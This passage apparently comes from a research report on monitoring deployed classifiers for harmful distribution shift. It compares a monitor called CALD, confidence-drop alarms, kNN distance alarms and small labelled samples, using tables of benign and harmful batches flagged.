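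A monitor cannot detect some failures without labels. Permuting the correct labels on ten datasets, while leaving the inputs alone, lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the ten, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without shift. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling procedure had slightly changed the inputs as well.

### Adding confidence or a few labels

To reduce alarms under benign shift, the researchers tried raising an alarm only when average confidence dropped and the anchor loss was low. They tested this rule with TabPFN and the fixed learning rate, and added a second set of Camelyon17 embeddings as another harmful case.

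| Condition for an alarm | Benign batches flagged | Harmful batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low anchor loss | 50% | 80% |
| Drop in confidence | 24% | 97% |
| Both | 17% | 77% |

Requiring both a distance alarm and a drop in confidence removed most of the false alarms, but using the drop in confidence alone gave a better balance. It caught 20 percentage points more of the harmful batches than the combination did, with a false alarm rate 7 points higher. It can miss failures where the model stays confident, as TabPFN did on some rows from unknown classes. It also flagged every Bank batch.

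Confidence flagged every Adult batch in the main benchmark but none in this test, possibly because the researchers chose the direction of each of the 15 existing scores so that its AUROC was at least 0.5. If they did this separately for each dataset and used the same direction for alarms, unusually high confidence would have counted as a warning on Adult. The kNN alarms on Adult could then also have come from unusually short distances.

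A small labelled sample measures harm directly. If a model's normal accuracy is 90%, about 70 labelled inputs can detect a fall to 80% four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a continuous monitor that applies the same principle to the model's running average loss. An operator can also wait for a distance alarm before labelling a sample, but on the CIFAR shift kNN would have raised an alarm for only one batch in ten.
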